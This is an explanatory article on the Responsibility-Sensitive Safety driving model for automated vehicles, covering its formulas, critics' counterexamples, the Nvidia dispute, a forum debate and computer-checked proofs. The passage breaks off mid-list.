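# Adversarial outside review of driving safety models and autonomous vehicle safety claims

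## What a driving safety model is and what RSS requires

A driving safety model is a published set of rules or formulas that defines safe driving for an automated vehicle (AV), independently of the software that drives it. An AV does all the driving itself, at least under stated conditions, with no human driver supervising. The model specifies, for example, how much room a car must leave behind the car in front and when it must start to brake. Because the developer publishes the rules, people outside the company can look for situations where the rules fail.

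The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli company Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a shared standard for the whole industry and its regulators. Mobileye's RSS page lists a China ITS Industry Alliance standard based on the model. Researchers still use RSS: *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, defines physical safety with it, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts its rules to driving functions that run outside the car. Mobileye bases its own cars' driving decisions on RSS, and Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reported that the company will soon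 operate such cars itself as well as supply the technology to carmakers.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A developer that calls its cars safe may be making a claim about the driving safety model, a vehicle or a fleet. Evidence that refutes one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others.

The model claim is that a car following the published rules will not cause a crash. A single counterexample refutes it. For RSS, a counterexample is a concrete scenario in which every assumption of the model holds and the car obeys every rule but still causes a crash. A critic can find one without access to a real car, either by working through the formulas by hand or by using falsification, an automated search for counterexamples that usually runs in a simulator. Mobileye has invited outsiders to look for scenarios that RSS does not handle since 2017, and did so again in *The Unwritten Rules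 of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023).

The vehicle claim is that a particular car, with its particular software, obeys the rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model's logic, gives an exact test. At every moment of a drive, either the safe-distance condition must hold, or the car must be carrying out the response that the rules prescribe, having begun it while the condition still held. A recording of a car that sits too close to the one ahead and fails to brake refutes the vehicle claim, even if the rules themselves are sound. Proving compliance in advance is much harder than catching a breach, because driving software combines numerical optimisation with machine learning. Intel, which owned Mobileye when RSS appeared, argues in an undated fact sheet, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, that a formal model is open to mathematical proof, so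 testing need only show that the implementation matches the specification. Showing this still takes a great deal of work for a system as complicated as a self-driving car.

The fleet claim, that these cars crash less often than human drivers do, is statistical. A critic needs crash counts, distances driven and a human crash rate from comparable roads to refute it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were scathing about claims of this type in their 2017 paper. They put the human rate at about one fatality per million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Showing that an AV is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and in their view any change to the planning software would restart the count. They also proved that a system with a probability p of crashing in each hour has at least a 14 per cent chance of driving 1/p hours without a crash, so a clean record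 of that length cannot distinguish it from a system that never crashes.

Mobileye has since adopted a statistical standard as well. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the average time between failures to be at least as long as for human drivers. It also requires the system to eliminate unreasonable risk and the developer to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

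### The five rules

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Courts decide what "reasonable" means case by case, usually after an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to define one interpretation of this duty mathematically beforehand. They wanted it to agree with human judgement, allow useful driving, and be something engineers could verify that a car follows.

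The demand for usefulness excludes some very safe rules. A car that changed lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust could wait a long time in city traffic and would block the cars behind it. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) define permissiveness as how free a system is to operate without violating its safety constraints. Nobody would buy a car whose safety rules had almost no permissiveness. The permissiveness of RSS is disputed, though *ScenePilot* describes RSS's safe distances as "intentionally conservative".

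The model turns five pieces of ordinary driving advice into definitions:

1. Stay far enough back never to run into the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving across into their path.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers grant, and never force it.
4. Take extra care wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

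Under the third rule, a green light gives a car priority, but the car must still avoid a collision if it can. If another car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, the car with the green light must brake when it has the distance to do so. The fifth rule lets a car break a traffic law to escape a collision. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) gives the example of crossing a solid line. But RSS does not let a car choose a minor crash to avoid a major one. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argued that a car cannot judge severity reliably, since the crash that seems milder might involve a baby in the back seat.

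### Safe distance

RSS measures distance along the lane (longitudinal) and across it (lateral). Along the lane, the safe distance is the gap that lets the rear car stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows and the rear car is slow to react. The rear car is usually the ego vehicle, the one whose behaviour is in question. The minimum safe gap combines three distances, and is never less than zero:

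$$d_{\min} = \max\{0,\; d_{\text{react}} + d_{\text{rear}} - d_{\text{front}}\}$$

$$d_{\text{react}} = \frac{\rho\,(v_r + u)}{2}, \qquad d_{\text{rear}} = \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad d_{\text{front}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}$$

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car.
- $\rho$ is the response time, the delay between the danger arising and the rear car starting to brake.
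- $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- $u$ is the speed the rear car has then reached, $v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho$.
- $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ is the hardest braking the model expects of the front car.

The distance $d_{\text{react}}$ is how far the rear car travels before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up the whole time. The distance $d_{\text{rear}}$ is how far it then travels while braking from the higher speed $u$. The front car's stopping distance, $d_{\text{front}}$, reduces the gap the rear car needs, because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

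In one case from Koopman and colleagues' table of distances, both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It then brakes at 0.6g or more, while the front car brakes at up to 1g. In the worst case, the rear car covers 12.9 metres before it brakes, reaching 26.5 metres per second, and needs another 59.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 31.9 metres. The safe gap is therefore 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9, or about 40.5 metres. The two-second rule would give a gap of 50 metres.

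The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. With a response time of one second and everything else unchanged, it grows to about 61 metres. Hasuo quotes other values from the research literature: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At the same speed, these give a gap of about 50.4 metres. If the rear car had to allow for unlimited braking by the front car, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the worked example would be 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should choose the values.

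For cars approaching each other head-on, the model adds the two stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. The lateral distance between two neighbouring cars is safe if they could accelerate sideways towards each other for the whole response time, then brake sideways until neither is drifting, and still have a small margin, written μ, between them. The margin is there because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

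The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. A person standing on a residential street, with a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², adds 50 centimetres to the safe distance.

### Dangerous situations, proper response and responsibility

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the lane and across it. Under RSS, a situation is therefore dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are unsafe at the same time. Cars side by side on a motorway are too close longitudinally, but they are in no danger while each keeps to its lane. Similarly, a car can safely follow another in the same lane, where the two are too close laterally, as long as it keeps its gap.

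Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the gap along the lane, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at no less than $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not move off. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, as in a careless cut-in, both cars must stop moving towards each other.

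When the other driver does not respond, the fifth rule requires the ego vehicle to swerve or brake further if it can find a manoeuvre that avoids the crash without breaching its duties to everyone else on the road.

Under these definitions, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. When all road users can see one another, any collision has at least one responsible party.

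An AV following a car at a safe distance may have no room to stop or steer away if that car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring every driver to leave enough room for this. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 m/s², the gap would be about 45 metres, which they judged too large for normal motorway traffic. They instead let the AV assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption fails, the AV may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule. The car that swerved behaved improperly but was not in the collision, and they concede that such a crash may have no clear culprit. The promise that a compliant car will never cause a crash therefore depends partly on how the model defines causing a crash.

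### Why the promise stops at causing a crash

A stronger guarantee, that the car will never be in a crash, is impossible. The 2017 paper gives the example of a car in the middle of a multi-lane road, with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If those vehicles close in, the car has nowhere to go, so no steering or braking rule can prevent a crash. Designers can't rule out this situation because it arises on any motorway with more than two lanes, and the paper notes that avoiding it would mean leaving the car in the car park.

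Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. Outside reviewers therefore cannot count a video of a compliant AV being hit from behind at a red light as a counterexample to RSS, although the crash still belongs in the fleet's crash statistics.

The paper separately proves from its definitions that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules, which it calls "utopia". The result does not apply if any road user breaks them.

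### How safety carries forward

The proof is by induction, the method of showing that something holds at the start and that each step preserves it. In the case of one car behind another in a single lane, the rear car starts stationary and may move off only when the gap is safe. There is no crash while the gap stays safe, and if it becomes unsafe, the rear car immediately begins its proper response. The definition of safe distance guarantees that this response, begun in time, will avoid a collision. The response ends with the gap safe again or with the rear car stopped until the gap is safe. Both outcomes return the cars to a safe state, and the argument repeats.

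RSS is useful in practice because the car does not need to predict the future. Hasuo describes it as reducing a question about what will happen later to a condition the car can check now. Shashua particularly wanted to exclude a "butterfly effect", in which a harmless-looking manoeuvre sets off a chain of reactions that ends in a crash several seconds later.

On a busy road, the car does the calculation separately for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest resulting limit. This works only because the definitions never require contradictory actions. If the rules also required a front car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car with one vehicle closing from behind and another braking ahead would have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS omits such a duty to avoid this conflict.

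### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the inputs to the formula are correct. The 2017 paper distinguishes three stages of driving (sensing, planning and acting), and the RSS rules constrain planning. If the cameras miss the car ahead, the formula cannot be applied to it. Smaller errors matter too. In the worked example, a car that mistakes a 35-metre gap for a 45-metre one will not brake. In its published safety methodology, Mobileye aims for zero failures in driving decisions but measures perception by the average time between errors that would lead to a crash.

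For the guarantee to hold, the front car must also brake no harder than the model assumes, and the rear car must be able to brake as hard as the model requires. The proof assumes that the front car's maximum braking is stronger than the rear car's guaranteed braking. Worn brakes, cold tyres or ice can make these figures wrong. Koopman and colleagues point out that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1g, but that some on public roads probably can. Suitable values depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the AV.

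Finally, other road users must behave reasonably. For example, the front car must not suddenly roll backwards, and a driver coming out of a hidden side road must not be travelling at an absurd speed. Hasuo compares this to a contract in which each vehicle keeps to certain limits and may rely on the others to do the same. Each rule applies to a particular scenario, such as following, crossing or merging, and the proof does not cover situations that no rule describes. Hasuo expected that writing a comprehensive list of rules would take enormous effort.

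### What publication opens to review

Mobileye published the definitions, formulas, proofs and assumptions behind RSS, so anyone can check the algebra, look for a scenario in which the rules contradict one another, or calculate how much road space the rules require. Hasuo mentions an open software library that implements some of the rules for use with simulators, and according to Intel's fact sheet, the Chinese company Baidu built an open-source version of RSS into its Apollo driving platform.

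Intel describes RSS as a "safety envelope", a layer separate from the planning software. It rejects any proposed action that could lead to danger. In principle, a reviewer could inspect this fairly simple layer without examining the planner. But the reviewer would need access to the layer as it runs in a Mobileye car, and the published equations do not provide that.

Perception is even harder for outsiders to judge. Mobileye uses two sensing systems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). To get the chance that both systems miss an object, the company multiplies the chances that each one does. This is valid only if the two systems fail independently, and checking that requires large amounts of sensor data.

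The parameter values matter just as much. The formula is public, but a car's maker or a regulator has to choose the values, and Mobileye presents being able to adjust them for each country as an advantage. Suppose an observer films an AV following 45 metres behind another car, both at 25 metres per second. The AV is keeping a safe distance under the values in Koopman and colleagues' example, but should already be braking under the values Hasuo quotes. Unless the observer knows which values the AV uses, they cannot tell whether it has broken its own rule.

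## What Mobileye asked critics to find, and how they answered

Mobileye has described in two different ways what a critic of RSS would have to find. In November 2017, Shashua wrote that a critic would need an accident scenario in which RSS assigns blame differently from "common sense" human judgement. In February 2023, Mobileye invited people in industry, academia and government to identify any scenario that an AV operating under RSS could not handle. Some of the replies, from Mobileye's own staff, a competitor and users of an internet forum, are arguments about imagined scenarios, which require neither a car nor a simulator.

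### Two invitations, two tests

To meet the 2017 test, a critic has to describe a crash, work out who is responsible under RSS, and show that people would judge responsibility differently. The 2023 test is about what the car can do, and it doesn't require a crash or a judgment about who is responsible.

Mobileye did not define "handle". It could mean avoiding a crash, not causing one, having a rule that applies, or getting through the traffic at all. The 2023 post also states that an AV following the five rules will never cause an accident and will respond safely and appropriately to any dangerous situation. Whether a scenario counts can depend on which invitation the critic is answering:

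| Scenario | 2017: does RSS assign blame wrongly? | 2023: does the AV fail to handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles close in on an AV on a motorway and hit it | No. RSS and common sense both blame the other drivers. | Yes, if handling it means avoiding the crash. No, if it means not causing one. |
| An AV slides off an empty, icy road | No. RSS assigns blame only between road users. | Yes, unless Mobileye attributes the crash to the car and not to the rules. |
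| An AV waits indefinitely beside a queue that never leaves the gap it requires | No. There is no crash. | Yes, if handling it includes making progress. |
| An AV pulls out of a side road, and a driver with right of way has time to brake but does not | Yes, if people would put part of the blame on the AV. | Yes, if handling it means avoiding the crash. |

Neither invitation gives an address for submissions, names a judge, sets a deadline or offers a reward, though both pages end with contact details for the press office. Mobileye's RSS page has no submission form, and there is no sign of a public log of critics' proposed scenarios. The closest thing to a formal route is a working group on safety in AV decision-making at the IEEE, an engineering standards body. Mobileye's page describes the group as open to companies across the industry, so it is of little use to an individual critic.

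### Mobileye's own test on 37 crash scenarios

When Shashua set out the 2017 test, he said Mobileye had already looked for a failure and found none. The company had used a study by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that sorts crashes into 37 scenarios according to what happened just before impact. Shashua said the scenarios covered 99.4 per cent of about six million crashes. He wrote that they "all fit into the RSS model" and promised to publish the analysis.

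NHTSA's *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007) covers crashes that involved at least one car, van or other light vehicle. Its 37 scenarios account for about 5,942,000 police-reported crashes.

Mobileye's published analysis, *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, is narrower than the 2017 statement suggests. It applies RSS only to scenarios with more than one road user, and it leaves out vehicle failure, loss of control and crashes into stationary objects. Mobileye stated that RSS also covers unstructured roads, meaning places without clear lanes, but that it had no space to show this.

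The analysis works through 14 named scenarios. Four involve hitting a vehicle ahead, three changing lane or drifting, two oncoming traffic, four junctions, and one a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The 99.4 per cent figure applies to the full list of 37 scenarios, and Mobileye does not give the share of crashes that remains after its exclusions.

Some of the exclusions are reasonable, since rules about how to treat other road users cannot stop a tyre from bursting. But an AV might not be able to handle a burst tyre, so anyone answering the 2023 invitation could fairly raise it.

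The gap over unstructured roads is smaller, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define safe distance for them. They consider every path that each vehicle could take while braking, given limits on how quickly it can change its turning circle. The distance is safe if none of these paths could make the vehicles collide. However, Mobileye's analysis did not apply these definitions to the crash scenarios.

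For each scenario, Mobileye identified when the situation became dangerous, worked out the proper response and named whoever failed to make it. The four scenarios with a vehicle ahead reduce to one case, in which the rear driver is to blame. If a car cuts in too closely, its driver is to blame.

Mobileye's stated aim was to show that a person would reach the same conclusions as RSS, but the company supplied both the human verdicts and the RSS verdicts. It cites no survey, court ruling or insurer's decision for any of the scenarios. The exercise is good evidence that RSS produces a verdict for common types of crash between road users, but weak evidence that other people would agree with those verdicts. The typology also uses crashes from 2004, with human drivers, so it would not include a type of crash that only AVs have.

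### The car that pulls out of a side road

One passage in Mobileye's analysis nearly supplies the counterexample Shashua asked for. In it, a car without priority pulls out in front of a car that has it. If the second car is far enough away to stop, RSS requires it to brake and allows the first car to drive on normally. If the second car fails to brake and hits the first, the second car alone is responsible.

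Mobileye concedes that people would often put some of the blame on the driver who pulled out. It argues that RSS only has to ensure that the AV is never cleared when people would blame it. An AV that has priority will brake for a car that pulls out, so it bears more responsibility than many people would demand.

This defence works when the AV has priority. Suppose instead that the AV is pulling out, and a distracted driver on the main road has time to stop but hits it. Under RSS the AV is not to blame, though Mobileye acknowledges that people would often hold it partly responsible. The scenario meets the 2017 test and violates Mobileye's one-directional standard. Mobileye says only that an AV in this position can merge in an "assertive, yet safe" way. An AV is also not to blame under RSS if it is hit while turning left across the path of an oncoming driver who had room to stop.

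Mobileye could reply that the disagreement is one of degree, since the distracted driver is at fault on either view. But under RSS, two parties can be responsible for the same crash if both failed to respond properly. Here only the distracted driver is responsible, because RSS requires no response from the car that pulled out.

### The child behind the parked car

A child who runs out from behind a parked car is a different problem, because the AV can't respond to someone it can't see. Mobileye first considers an AV that always prepares for the worst case, in which a child running at 10 km/h could come into view only 0.3 metres ahead of it. To be sure of stopping in time, the AV would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. Mobileye rejects this as too defensive.

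The argument relies on a figure that appears to be wrong. Both the analysis and the RSS paper put the safe distance for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, or about 2.7 metres per second, at roughly 15 metres. They use the same parameters as for a standing pedestrian: a delay of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². During the delay, the runner covers 1.6 metres and speeds up to 3.7 metres per second. The distance they then need to stop is

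$$\frac{3.7^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 3.4 \text{ metres}$$

The total is about 5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give 15 metres as the height of a triangle containing the runner's possible paths, but that height is still the distance the runner could cover straight ahead. The same calculation gives exactly 50 centimetres for the standing pedestrian, as both documents state, so it seems to be the intended method. The error may have come from leaving out the division by 2 × 2, which gives 15.3 metres.

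A safe distance that is too long makes the AV more cautious, so the slip does not create a danger, but it does change who is to blame. For example, a car might cross the road 10 metres in front of a runner, who fails to stop and collides with it. The car is responsible if the safe distance is 15 metres, but the runner is responsible if it is 5 metres.

The corrected figure also slightly weakens the case against preparing for the worst. The uncorrected figure, 15 metres, is wider than most residential streets, so an AV would have to crawl wherever it was on the road. With the corrected figure, it could drive normally if it stayed more than about 5 metres from the parked cars, but few residential streets have that much room.

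Mobileye's solution was a rule that compares average speeds. The AV is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who had been hidden if it met two conditions. First, it did not accelerate when the pedestrian came into view, and then braked until it stopped or the collision happened. Second, its average speed from when the pedestrian came into view until impact was lower than the pedestrian's. A separate condition requires the AV to have been driving at a reasonable speed beforehand.

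Both averages cover the same period, so the rule really compares distances. The AV is cleared if it travelled less far than the child did. An earlier version of the RSS paper contains a similar rule and derives from it the highest constant speed at which an AV can be certain of never being responsible:

$$v_{\max}(x) = a_{\min,\text{brake}}\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{a_{\min,\text{brake}}}}\right)$$

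Here $x$ is the sideways distance between the AV and the place where the child emerges. At this speed, the AV needs exactly $x$ metres to react and stop. With the response time and braking that Hasuo quotes (0.3 seconds and 4 m/s²), an AV could drive at about 11 km/h when passing 2 metres from the parked cars, and at about 19 km/h when passing 5 metres from them. To drive at 30 km/h, it would have to be about 11 metres away.

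In one example, an AV and a child are both moving at 10 km/h when the child appears 2 metres to the side and about 1.6 metres ahead. The AV brakes but hits the child at roughly 4 km/h. By then the AV has travelled 1.6 metres and the child 2 metres, so under Mobileye's rule the child is responsible. Mobileye calls this kind of verdict common sense. Others may object to blaming a small child for chasing a ball, but an AV that obeyed the rule would be moving slowly when it hit anyone.

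The later version of the RSS paper drops the comparison of speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead let the AV assume that hidden road users stay within speed limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. For a child behind a parked car, they write that the AV can assume "the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in". The result depends on the chosen limit. If the AV must allow for a child running at 10 km/h, it has to crawl again. If it may assume that hidden children stay where they are, it could pass a row of parked cars at the posted speed limit, hit a child and still have obeyed the rules. Outside a school, many people would blame the car. The later version is therefore more vulnerable to the 2017 test than the rule it replaced.

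### A competitor's objections

Nvidia, the American chipmaker, published a rival model called the Safety Force Field in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the principle that every road user should begin a safety procedure, usually braking, before it is too late. The model calculates the region of space and time each vehicle could occupy while braking, from the gentlest braking the procedure allows to the hardest that is physically possible. The paper calls this region the vehicle's claimed set.

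When two claimed sets are about to overlap, each driver must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as the safety procedure would. A vehicle's claimed set does not grow while the vehicle carries out the procedure. If every driver begins the procedure in time, the sets never overlap and the vehicles never collide.

The document does not name RSS, but it criticises a model that, like RSS, measures distances along and across the lane separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. Nistér and colleagues describe a driver on a congested motorway who has to edge diagonally into the next lane at low speed. The front corner of the car enters the lane while its rear is still alongside another vehicle. Neither distance is safe, so the model forbids a manoeuvre that drivers perform every day.

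The objection seems correct for a change between parallel lanes. Under RSS, the two cars are already too close along the lane, so the merging car has to stop moving sideways as soon as the lateral distance becomes unsafe. The objection is weaker for slip roads and junctions, where RSS has separate definitions and treats the car nearer the meeting point as the one in front. Even for parallel lanes, the scenario shows that RSS is not permissive enough, not that it is unsafe. This matters under the 2023 test if handling a traffic jam includes getting into the right lane.

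Nistér and colleagues also disagree with RSS about right of way. Under RSS, who must brake depends partly on who has priority. The Safety Force Field requires everyone to respond to an impending collision, whoever has priority, and leaves traffic rules to a separate layer of software. Nvidia argues that a car might misread a traffic light or sign, so its last defence against a crash should not depend on reading it correctly. Nistér and colleagues admit that, because of this separation, a car can drive into a junction, stop there and block everyone else without breaking any Safety Force Field constraint.

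Mobileye replied the following week by accusing Nvidia of copying. In Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), Shashua called the Safety Force Field a "close replica" of RSS. He argued that Nvidia's "safety procedure" was RSS's proper response under another name, and that its "reaction time" was RSS's response time. He added that Nvidia had approached Mobileye about working together in 2018 and had then withdrawn.

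The two models are indeed similar. Both assume a limit on how hard other vehicles will brake, and both come with a proof that nobody would crash if everyone complied. But some of the terms that Shashua matched work differently. Unlike RSS, Nvidia's model leaves the response time out of the core constraints, and each manufacturer adds whatever margin its own system needs. Nistér and colleagues argue that a standard should govern behaviour that others can observe, such as when a car starts to brake. An outside reviewer could then check for compliance without knowing how quickly the car's computer reacts.

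Shashua's main technical complaint was that Nvidia had not specified the safety procedure, apart from one example that he considered too simple to allow useful driving. Nvidia's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, its documentation for software developers, partly answers this by listing three options: stop while holding the current steering angle, stop while driving straight ahead, or stop while lining up with the road. Developers can also make some claimed sets grow over time to allow for uncertainty and reaction time.

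Nvidia also overstated its case. On its developer site, it presents handling car parks and roads without lane markings as unique to the Safety Force Field, but the RSS paper has definitions for unstructured roads.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded at a conference in Tel Aviv the day after Shashua's article appeared. Baumer (2019), in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, reported that Huang called Shashua "wrong in this matter". Huang also said the two companies shared a goal but used different methods, and that the industry should encourage new ideas. Neither man discussed the diagonal lane change, the one concrete scenario in the dispute.

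A competitor has the expertise to find faults in a safety model and a commercial reason to publicise them, but also a reason to present its own product as the answer. Mobileye's response may have discouraged other critics, since the article that repeated its open invitation to improve RSS ended with an assertion of Mobileye's intellectual property rights in the model.

### The argument on LessWrong

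The longest public argument about the promise itself took place in 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose users often discuss AI safety. It began with David Manheim's post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. Manheim wanted to show that mathematical proof can help make physical systems safe, and used self-driving cars as the example. He proposed running the car on software whose basic operations engineers have proved correct, and measuring how often the car's sensors fail. RSS would supply the definition of safe driving, and a simple, verified program would block any action by the car's neural network that broke the RSS rules.

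Manheim originally wrote that cars following RSS would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. A commenter he addresses as Oliver called this an obvious falsehood. Oliver said that RSS did not mention pedestrians. He also said that a road might be more slippery than the car had estimated, that the car might misunderstand the road layout even with accurate sensors, and that an obstruction might force it to leave the road for a few metres.

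The original complaint about pedestrians was mistaken, because the RSS paper has a section on them. Oliver accepted this but called the treatment cursory and argued that it amounts to assuming pedestrians follow RSS too. The "utopia" proof does assume this, but the rules for an individual car do not, since they require the car to brake for a pedestrian who steps out without priority, provided the car is still at a safe distance.

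The obstruction is not a counterexample either, since RSS has rules for driving outside marked lanes. The slippery road and the misread layout are more serious, because in both cases the car could crash without any other road user doing anything wrong. They show that a car running RSS software can still cause a crash, which counts against a broad reading of the 2023 promise. They do not refute the model claim, because the proof assumes that the car can brake as hard as required and knows where it is. Manheim replied that engineers already deal with such failures through ordinary safety analysis, which his proposal included as a separate step.

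Oliver mainly distinguished between having an accident and causing one. Manheim conceded that "have" was wrong and changed it to "cause". He defended the narrower claim by arguing that no driver can guarantee avoiding every crash. If a system counted as safe only when nothing bad could happen around it, he wrote, the only safe AI would be a "universal dictator" with control over everyone else.

Oliver was not satisfied with "cause" either, and said a car could obey RSS and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if it made false assumptions about how they behave. Oliver offered to construct a formal example but did not post one. Manheim pointed to the rule that keeps a car at least 50 centimetres from a standing pedestrian. That rule protects people the car can see. The later RSS paper's treatment of hidden pedestrians would have given Oliver a better example, that of a car driving quickly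 past parked vehicles because it assumes no child will run out.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could define "cause" precisely enough, and asked who is at fault when a car skids on oil. It might be a saboteur who poured the oil or a lorry driver who spilled it. If the road is icy, it might be the city that failed to salt it.

In the oil case, the car fails to make the proper response because oil it could not detect keeps it from braking at the required rate. Applied literally, RSS makes the car responsible, while common sense would blame the saboteur. This is a counterexample under the 2017 wording, but it does not violate Mobileye's one-directional standard, because RSS assigns the AV more blame than people would.

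Other participants questioned whether such a proof is possible or useful. One predicted that a program strict enough to guarantee safety would restrict the car so much that it could not drive well. Manheim thought the necessary checks were mostly simple limits on speed and distance, but acknowledged that the fifth rule, on evading a crash, would be the hardest to verify.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made the most general objection. A car has to recognise when it doesn't know what it is looking at, so that it can slow down. Dietterich considered this problem solved for the kinds of variation a system has met in training, but not for new things. He mentioned toddlers, deer, kangaroos and the new types of personal transport that keep coming onto the market, all of which move in ways that are hard to predict. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because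 no one can guarantee that a system will notice everything unfamiliar.

This objection is that a proof about the RSS rules cannot establish that a car is safe on a real road, where the possible situations are endless. It does not include a scenario that breaks the rules. Inviting critics to find a missing scenario cannot settle the question, because their failure to think of one does not show that none exists.

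Manheim agreed that no one can prove general safety in an open world, but said this did not affect the narrower aim of building a car that does not cause accidents. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions openly and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. Manheim liked the proposal and added the words to his title. He also added a list of exceptions to the post, including pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors.

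The longer list makes the claim more accurate and harder to refute. Pedestrians who run into the road are an ordinary hazard of city driving, and once the claim excludes them, a crash with one no longer counts against it.

### Who could settle a dispute

Oliver tried to turn the argument into a bet. Another user, Martin Randall, had marked one of Oliver's statements as something he would bet on, and Oliver asked him to name a third party he would trust to decide. Randall had only meant to dispute the claim that RSS does not mention pedestrians. He had found a reference to children near a school in an archived copy of Mobileye's website. They did not agree on a third party, and the thread records no bet.

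Mobileye's own challenge has the same gap, because its 2017 test compares RSS with common sense without specifying whose common sense counts or how a critic should measure it. A survey of drivers, a panel of accident investigators or a set of court judgments could each provide a standard, but they might disagree about the side-road and hidden-child cases. Without a stated standard, Mobileye in practice judges whether a scenario defeats its own model.

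Mobileye has a financial interest in what critics conclude about RSS. In its analysis of the 37 scenarios, the company argues that an agreed model would protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability". One of the LessWrong commenters saw this as a reason for Mobileye to make RSS look sounder than it is. Shashua had already said it was a misunderstanding to think RSS was designed to make manufacturers immune.

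He also expected to discover more scenarios over time and said that Mobileye would update the model if necessary. That is a sensible way to develop a standard, but a successful counterexample may lead to a revision without anyone recording that the earlier version failed. The rule for hidden pedestrians changed between versions of the RSS paper, and without a public log, an outsider cannot tell whether a critic's scenario prompted the change.

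## Checking RSS by proof and logic

Arguments over imagined scenarios often go unresolved because people read the same rule in different ways. An outsider can remove that ambiguity by restating the rules in a formal logic, a language in which every term has one exact meaning and a computer can check each step of an argument. The outsider then tries to prove Mobileye's claims about the rules, or to derive a consequence from them that nobody would accept. This requires only the published model, not a car or access to Mobileye's software.

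### Why check a proof that Mobileye has already published

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved their following-distance rule by hand. Hasuo pointed out in 2022 that people can easily make mistakes in such proofs, especially for complicated driving scenarios, and suggested using a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

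Hasuo's write-up of the hand proof shows where a mistake could go unnoticed. The proof takes the worst case the formula allows for and compares the two cars' speeds at each moment. Hasuo finds four possible patterns. The rear car may be faster throughout, slower throughout, or slower at first and then faster, which can happen in two ways. In all four, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the formula only has to ensure the cars are apart at those two moments. The list of patterns is complete only if the front car's hardest braking is stronger than the rear car's guaranteed braking, an assumption Hasuo calls "crucial".

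### A computer-checked proof of the safe distance

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked RSS in KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their model is a loop. On each pass, the rear car compares the gap with the RSS safe distance. If the gap is large enough, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits; otherwise, the rear car must brake as RSS requires. The cars then move under the ordinary equations of motion for any length of time up to the response time ρ. The proof covers every choice the loop allows, so it applies to any controller that makes only those choices.

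The proof is by induction, like Mobileye's own, and the statement that each pass of the loop preserves is called the loop invariant. Strauss and Mitsch's invariant has two parts:

- The rear car is behind the front car.
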